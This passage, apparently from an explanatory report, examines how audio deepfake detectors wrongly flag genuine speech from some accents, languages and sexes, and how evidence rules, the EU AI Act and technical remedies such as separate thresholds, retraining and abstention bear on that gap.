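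The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would require notice to the other side. Under its accompanying note, which also covers underrepresented speakers, a judge should consider whether the training data represents "the population involved in the case at hand", whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated it. A lawyer for a South Asian woman could use that wording to challenge a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019.

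Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. Lawyers can still raise the same points under Rule 702 whenever an expert testifies.

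### A draft rule for deepfake claims

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. A party who says that generative AI fabricated a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party did so, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who was there would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake could fool that person too.

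Wrongful flags would matter much more under this rule, because a flag could supply the initial evidence of fabrication and the owner of a genuine recording would then have to prove that it is real. A lawyer might also argue that the flag needn't meet the Rule 702 standard at that stage, because judges deciding preliminary questions aren't bound by most evidence rules. If detectors flag some speakers more often, those speakers would have to prove their recordings authentic more often. A judge could prevent much of this by asking for the likelihood ratio for similar speakers before accepting a flag as enough initial evidence.

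Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, compression artifacts, audio glitches and the lack of the original file. Detector scores aren't on the list. Many messaging apps strip metadata and compress sound, so a genuine forwarded voice message could show several of these signs.

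The committee has waited because few judges have encountered the problem. In a 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey didn't cover state courts, and it couldn't count cases that never reached a judge, such as one where a prosecutor drops a genuine recording after a detector flags it.

### The EU AI Act

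The final text of the EU's AI Act doesn't support the broad claim that deepfake detection is a high-risk application, made by Staněk and colleagues, who cite Article 6(1) and Annex III. Article 6(1) concerns products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and their safety components. Annex III applies through a separate paragraph, and its biometric entries cover identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. A program that judges only whether a voice is synthetic does none of these.

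The claim was closer to the European Commission's original proposal. The 2021 draft of Annex III explicitly included systems that law enforcement authorities use to detect deepfakes. The legislators removed that entry before adopting the Act in 2024, but kept another for systems that the police, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions.

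Whether a police voice detector is high-risk therefore depends on how one reads the remaining entry. Deciding whether a recording is authentic looks like a clear case of evaluating its reliability, but a detector's maker could point out that the legislators deliberately removed deepfake detection, or rely on an exemption for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The argument that a detector is high-risk seems stronger when its score goes into a case file, and weaker when police use it to sort material before anyone investigates. Annex III also covers systems that help a court research and interpret facts, which might include a detector that a judge uses but wouldn't include one that a defence lawyer buys.

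The provider of a high-risk system must train and test it on data that sufficiently represents the people it will be used on, and must check for bias. The provider must also include the system's performance for specific groups in the instructions, where appropriate. For a voice detector, this could mean publishing false positive rates by accent and language, which defendants and courts currently lack.

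As adopted, the Act applied these duties to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. If that change has taken effect, they may not yet bind the supplier of a police detector. Each country's law, not the Act, determines what evidence its courts may hear. In much of continental Europe, judges weigh expert evidence freely instead of applying an admissibility test like Rule 702.

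## What narrows the gap between groups, and at what cost?

Setting a separate threshold for each group can almost eliminate a gap in wrongful flags, but the detector then often misses more fakes of one group's voices. Adding genuine speech from the group the detector misjudges can reduce both wrongful flags and missed fakes, but may take thousands of recordings. Nearly all the controlled tests of these remedies on speech detectors compare women with men. No published test seems to have counted wrongful flags by English accent before and after a remedy.

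### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' false positive rates:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{FPR}}=\left|\mathrm{FPR}_a(t_a)-\mathrm{FPR}_b(t_b)\right|$$

Here $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the thresholds for groups $a$ and $b$, which are equal if everyone has the same one. Equalized odds also takes missed fakes into account:

$$\mathrm{EOD}=\left|\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b\right|+\left|\mathrm{FNR}_a-\mathrm{FNR}_b\right|$$

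The sum of the gaps in the two error rates is zero only when both rates are the same for both groups. Some researchers use the larger gap instead.

With more than two groups, researchers often use GARBE, the index that El Kheir and colleagues applied to speech detectors. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) sets out its formula for speaker verification. With a detector's errors substituted, the part that covers wrongful flags is

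$$G_{\mathrm{FPR}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{FPR}_i-\mathrm{FPR}_j\right|}{2n^2\,\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups and $\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}$ is their average rate. Missed fakes have a matching term, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

$$\mathrm{GARBE}=\alpha\,G_{\mathrm{FPR}}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\mathrm{FNR}}$$

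For two groups, $G_{\mathrm{FPR}}$ reduces to the difference between their rates divided by the sum.

Because the index is relative, it can improve as a detector gets worse. For the women in FairSSD's accent test, $G_{\mathrm{FPR}}$ works out at 0.72 at the high threshold and 0.31 at the balanced one. The detector looks fairer at the threshold where it flags 73.8% of South Asian women's clips than at the one where it flags 27.5%. Plain differences have a similar weakness. El Kheir and colleagues praise detectors built on EAT, a network pretrained on general sounds, for performing evenly across groups. One of these detectors had almost no gap between the sexes, but its equal error rates were 58.4% for women and 57.8% for men, both worse than guessing.

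### More genuine speech from the missing group

New training speech reduced errors on non-native English and on the South-East Asian languages in SEA-Spoof. The best evidence on how much speech it takes comes from the July 2026 study in which Fursule and colleagues varied the share of women's and men's clips. These are the average rates of wrongful flags for the detectors built on WavLM, with one threshold for both sexes:

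| Training speech | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| All the women's clips and a quarter of the men's | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| All the women's clips and half of the men's | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| All the women's clips and three-quarters of the men's | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| All the clips from both | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Adding the first quarter of the men's clips improved results for both sexes but didn't narrow the gap, which shrank only with the next two quarters. The last row has the smallest gap, which Fursule and colleagues count as a benefit of pooling everyone's speech. But the detectors in that row wrongly flagged more women and more men than those in the row above, so a customer of either sex would be better off with the slightly less equal detectors.

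A quarter of the men's genuine clips was about 10,000 recordings across the 32 detectors. Few accents have that much labelled speech.

Adding more speakers to the training data may not help much either. Huang and colleagues found that the variety of languages and speech generators in the data affected detection, while the variety of speakers had little effect. They measured overall performance, so the effects on wrongful flags could be different.

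### Balancing genuine speech against fakes

Training data can also be lopsided, with many kinds of fake speech and few kinds of genuine speech. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, compared two English training sets with about 50,000 genuine clips each. One combined older ASVspoof sets, which have more than 100 speech generators but few speakers, and the other came from ASVspoof 5, which has many more speakers and fewer generators. They trained the same detector design on each set and tested it on In-the-Wild, the collection of celebrity clips, labelling a clip synthetic if the detector put the probability above 50%.

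Accuracy and F1 scores imply that the detector trained on many generators flagged about 44% of genuine segments and missed 7% of fakes, while the one trained on many speakers flagged about 3% of genuine segments and missed 57% of fakes. To balance the two kinds of error, Pham and colleagues would have had to set the threshold at a probability of about 96% for the first detector and about 3% for the second.

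At the 50% threshold, a detector trained on both sets was 80% accurate, compared with 71% and 75% for detectors trained on one set alone. Speaker variety may not fully explain the gain, because the first set had 16 fakes for every genuine clip and the second had about five. A detector trained mostly on fakes tends to rate every clip as more likely to be synthetic. The test also didn't compare groups of speakers.

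Giving extra weight to a group's clips is an easier way to balance a corpus, but it can raise error rates and widen the gap between groups. Fursule and colleagues (May 2026) reweighted clips by sex and label on ASVspoof 5, where women's and men's speech was already balanced. Equal error rates rose for both sexes with both detectors, and the reported gap in false positives grew from 7.8 to 12.7 points for one detector and from 5.4 to 9.8 for the other.

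### Synthetic accents and matched fakes

Collecting genuine accented speech is expensive, so Liu, Kukanov and colleagues used synthetic speech instead in *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2024). They used Google's text-to-speech service to read English sentences in 14 English accents and with the voices of 78 other languages, then added the 418,000 clips to the training data as fakes. On a test of Catalan, Hausa, Indonesian, Malay and Tamil, one detector's equal error rate fell from 33.5% to about 25%. The 14 English accents alone made almost no difference. A detector built on WavLM got worse on the same test, with its equal error rate rising from 39.2% to 48.0%.

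This method could increase wrongful flags. Because the new accents appear only in fakes, a detector could learn to treat an accent as a sign of synthesis. Liu and colleagues did not count flags on genuine accented speech. Adding a private corpus that was 99.9% English, with 421,135 genuine clips and 60,504 fakes, helped far more, cutting the same error rate from 33.5% to 5.7%. They did not separate the effect of the genuine clips from the effect of the fakes.

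The safer approach is to make each fake from a genuine clip, so that both have the same speaker, accent and words. *AFSS* (Nguyen-Le, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) did this using only genuine speech from ASVspoof 2019, either converting each voice into a slightly altered version of itself or passing the clip through a vocoder. Across seven test sets, the resulting detector's average equal error rate was 5.45%, against 6.77% for the best of five earlier detectors. On ASVspoof 2019, it did worse than four of the five, at 2.72% against 0.44% for the best.

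An accent can't separate the two classes in such a training set, but the method could still cause wrongful flags. Like other training on vocoded speech, it could make a detector flag people who use noise-removal software. Nguyen-Le and colleagues also designed the training penalty so that a mistake on a fake always counts for more than a mistake on a genuine clip. This would tend to raise the detector's scores and so increase wrongful flags at a fixed threshold, an effect that can't be seen in an equal error rate. They didn't test the method on different groups of speakers, and by "bias" they mean a detector's reliance on irrelevant features of its training data.

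### Changing the training objective

A developer can also add the gap itself to the penalty that training reduces. In the May study, Fursule and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}+\lambda\left(\left|\mathrm{FPR}_f-\mathrm{FPR}_m\right|+\left|\mathrm{FNR}_f-\mathrm{FNR}_m\right|\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty described in the first section, $f$ and $m$ stand for women and men, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters. Training works through small batches of clips, 24 in this case, so each combination of sex and label had about six. One clip can then move a group's error rate by about 17 points, and the penalty mostly follows noise. They also tried a version that estimates the rates over the whole training set.

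A third method, adversarial training, adds a small classifier that predicts the speaker's sex from the detector's internal features, and trains the detector to make that prediction harder. The table compares these methods with separate thresholds for women and men. Each pair of equal error rates lists women first.

| Method | AASIST: printed gap in false positives | AASIST: equal error rates | wav2vec 2.0 with ResNet-18: printed gap in false positives | wav2vec 2.0 with ResNet-18: equal error rates |
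|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.8 points | 24.9%, 21.4% | 5.4 points | 28.4%, 27.0% |
| Penalty on each batch | 11.0 | 30.9%, 26.5% | 5.7 | 25.9%, 25.4% |
| Penalty over the whole training set | 6.7 | 25.8%, 23.2% | 5.8 | 31.7%, 30.3% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8 | 22.5%, 19.3% | 5.7 | 34.0%, 33.7% |
| Separate thresholds | 3.6 | 24.9%, 21.4% | 1.4 | 28.4%, 27.0% |

None of the three training methods narrowed the gap by more than about a point. Adversarial training made AASIST more accurate for both sexes but made the other detector much worse. Fursule and colleagues had predicted this, because AASIST encoded most information about sex in a few features, while the other detector spread it across many. Erasing or averaging those few features after training cut AASIST's gap to 5.0 points and had no effect on the other detector.

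Noisy estimates would be a bigger problem for accents, because ten accents and two labels make 20 combinations, and a batch of 24 clips would have about one clip for each.

### Separate thresholds for women and men

Using a separate threshold for each sex worked best in the May study and doesn't require retraining. Fursule and colleagues used development clips to find the threshold at which each sex's false positive and false negative rates were equal, then applied those thresholds to the test clips. The gap in false positives between the sexes fell by 54% for AASIST and by about 75% for the other detector.

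They say this doesn't reduce accuracy because the equal error rates didn't change. But a group's equal error rate doesn't depend on the threshold in use, so it can't show a loss of accuracy. For AASIST, the gap between groups in the share of fakes caught widened from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which offset most of the gain. For the other detector, it narrowed from 3.4 to 1.5 points. The paper defines this measure inconsistently, and the second detector's figures make more sense if its two errors are swapped. In that case, the gap in wrongful flags fell by a little over half, from 3.4 to 1.5 points, and the 75% reduction was for missed fakes.

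The invented example from the first section shows when separate thresholds work. Most speakers' genuine scores centre on −2 and their synthetic scores on +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one group's genuine scores centre on −1 instead, while its synthetic scores are the same as everyone else's.

| Thresholds | Most speakers: wrongful flags | Most speakers: missed fakes | Group: wrongful flags | Group: missed fakes |
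|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 for everyone | 0.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0 for most, 1 for the group | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With any single threshold, the detector misses fakes at the same rate in both groups but wrongly flags real speakers at different rates. Separate thresholds can equalise the wrongful flags, but the detector then misses seven times as many fakes of the underrepresented group's voices. If that group's synthetic scores had also moved up by 1, as seems to have happened with VeriSpoof on Russian, thresholds of 0 and 1 would give 2.3% for both errors in both groups.

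In the harder case, a bank could still make both error rates equal across groups by giving everyone else a worse detector. With a threshold of 0.5, the group's two error rates would both be 6.7%. The bank could match this for other customers by randomly reversing about 4.6% of its verdicts on them. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, warn against this kind of "levelling down", which narrows a gap only by harming the people who were better off.

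### Choosing which error to equalise

The July study compared several rules for setting thresholds. The table gives the average gaps between women and men across 32 speech generators and nine mixes of training speech.

| Rule | Gap in wrongful flags | Gap in missed fakes |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Each sex's own equal error rate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Equal wrongful flags | 0.0 | 3.0 |
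| Equal missed fakes | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Equal share of clips flagged | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The second rule, which worked well in May, barely helped here, and Fursule and colleagues advise against using it when the training data is unbalanced. They recommend equalizing the rate of wrongful flags across groups for everyday voice logins, and the rate of missed fakes where a successful fraud would do more damage.

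When detectors were trained only on women's speech, a single threshold wrongly flagged 2.6% of women and 4.9% of men. The rule that equalizes wrongful flags brought both rates to 3.8%, so fewer men but more women were wrongly flagged. The detectors then caught 97.9% of fakes of women and 94.0% of fakes of men. Fursule and colleagues also report much larger losses in detection, with catch rates of 84% to 92% for some mixes of training speech. But in one of these mixes, the women's rate of wrongful flags was 1.2% under both rules, while the reported catch rate fell from 98.7% to 92.4%. Those larger losses are doubtful because changing only the threshold should move the two rates together.

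The gap in equal error rates stayed at 1.3 points under every rule, even one that used the test labels. Fursule and colleagues conclude that developers must address unfairness during training. They are right if the aim is to detect fakes of both sexes equally well. But genuine callers care about being wrongly flagged, and one rule almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags.

### Would separate thresholds work for accents?

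Sex is an easy test case because the study had two groups, plenty of clips for each and a label on every clip. Accents are harder because they vary gradually, there are far more of them, and each would need enough genuine recordings to set its own threshold. A developer with 300 genuine clips of an accent who wanted to flag 1% of them would have to place the threshold just below the three highest scores, and those three clips might all have been recorded on one noisy phone.

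Results for deepfake faces suggest that using many small groups could cause problems. Brown and Russell split faces into 14 groups by sex and ethnicity, as guessed by a classifier, and chose thresholds that maximised accuracy for the worst-off group on validation images. On test images, the largest gap in wrongful flags between groups rose from 5.7 to 15.9 points with one detector and from 5.3 to 18.7 with another. Accuracy for the worst-off group also fell, although the thresholds were meant to raise it. The thresholds carried over poorly to new images, but they weren't set to equalise wrongful flags, so a different rule might do better.

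They also tried correcting scores without labels. A small network took the detector's score and a numerical summary of the face, and learned which kinds of face the detector misjudged. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 95.8% with one detector and from 94.9% to 95.6% with the other. The gap in wrongful flags changed little, falling from 5.7 to 5.4 points with the first detector and rising from 5.3 to 6.3 with the second. A version for speech could use a summary of the voice instead.

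A bank that wants accent thresholds has to know each caller's accent, and a classifier that guesses it will make mistakes. In the example above, suppose the classifier recognises 80% of the group's callers and gives them the threshold of 1, while the rest get 0. The group's rate of wrongful flags is then

$$0.8\times 2.3\%+0.2\times 15.9\%\approx 5.0\%$$

which is much better than 15.9% but still twice the rate for everyone else. The callers it fails to recognise get no benefit, and they may well be people with mixed or rare accents.

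Adjusting a detector for language is easier than adjusting it for accent, because many banks already ask callers to choose a language. Those banks could follow Xiao and Dang's advice to set a threshold with genuine speech in the new language, without guessing the caller's language.

### Discrimination law and impostors

Setting different thresholds for different groups may conflict with anti-discrimination laws. In the US, Title VII bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated a voice check in an interview as such a test, an employer couldn't set a more lenient threshold for Nigerian applicants, even to correct a known error. UK law generally doesn't let an organisation justify treating people differently because of their race, though it permits some proportionate measures to overcome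 a disadvantage. It also allows more favourable treatment of disabled people, so a separate threshold for callers who stutter would carry less legal risk.

The law is another obstacle to using group labels. The GDPR restricts the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, and the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. A program that sorts callers by accent into "South Asian" and "British" comes close to inferring race, although accent and race aren't the same. Using group labels only to test a detector is easier to defend, and the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

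Fraudsters could also exploit a lenient threshold. If the bank guesses the accent from the call, an impostor can add that accent to a cloned voice. In the example, a clone with ordinary synthetic scores would get past the detector 15.9% of the time instead of 2.3%. If the bank takes the accent from the customer's record instead, the impostor can still target customers who have the lenient threshold, so the people it was meant to help would become the easiest to defraud.

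### Declining to give a verdict

A detector could also decline to judge speech that is unlike its training data. The difficulty is knowing when to decline, because an ordinary detector can be very confident about a recording unlike any it has learned from. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *FADEL*, address this with a method called evidential learning. In its usual form, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each verdict, $e_g$ for genuine and $e_s$ for synthetic, and the uncertainty is

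$$u=\frac{2}{e_g+e_s+2}$$

The uncertainty $u$ is 1 with no evidence either way and 0.2 with eight units of evidence in total. Kang and colleagues found that average uncertainty closely tracked the equal error rate across speech generators. That result concerns unfamiliar fakes, and the relationship might not hold for genuine speakers with unfamiliar accents.

A simpler method is to withhold any verdict whose confidence falls below a cutoff. *Towards Reliable Audio Deepfake Attribution and Model Recognition* (2025) applies this to programs that name the generator behind a fake. It sets the cutoff on the training data, aiming to keep accuracy there at 85% or more, and labels anything below the cutoff "unknown". A cutoff set this way could be too low for accents missing from the training data.

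Declining to judge some clips would also affect groups unequally. Suppose the detector in the example calls a clip synthetic if it scores above 1, genuine if it scores below 0, and gives no verdict in between. It would then flag 2.3% of the group's genuine clips instead of 15.9%, but give no verdict on another 13.6%, compared with 2.1% for everyone else. The group's callers would therefore face extra checks about six times as often. This is still a big improvement if the extra check is a tap in the bank's app, but not if the bank treats "no verdict" as a flag.

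### Publishing false positive rates by group

Publishing each group's false positive rate lets a buyer avoid a detector that performs poorly for the buyer's customers or choose a more suitable threshold, though it doesn't change the detector's scores. A useful report would also state the threshold and the number of speakers and clips in each group. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), which introduced the GARBE index, recommends stating each group's definition and size, because testers could otherwise choose groups that produce a better index value.

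Fursule and colleagues propose that certifying a detector should require error rates for each sex and type of fake, six fairness measures including the gap in wrongful flags, and the sex balance of the training data. A testing standard for systems that match identities, such as face recognition, already calls for the differences and ratios of error rates between groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. The standard covers false matches and failures to match, so using it alone wouldn't show a bank how often a detector rejects genuine speech from each group.

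A detector could meet a target based on the wrong measure and still flag most genuine callers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) proposes that equal error rates on unfamiliar languages should be within five percentage points of those on familiar ones. The larger VeriSpoof model would have met that target while flagging more than nine in ten genuine Russian clips.

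Some organisers could publish the rate at which genuine speech is wrongly flagged in each language without collecting new data. Just over half of the 50,000 genuine clips in the *RADAR Challenge 2026* come from Common Voice, which supplies speech for all six of the challenge's language conditions. The organisers could reduce the effect of different recording conditions by comparing these rates within the Common Voice clips alone.
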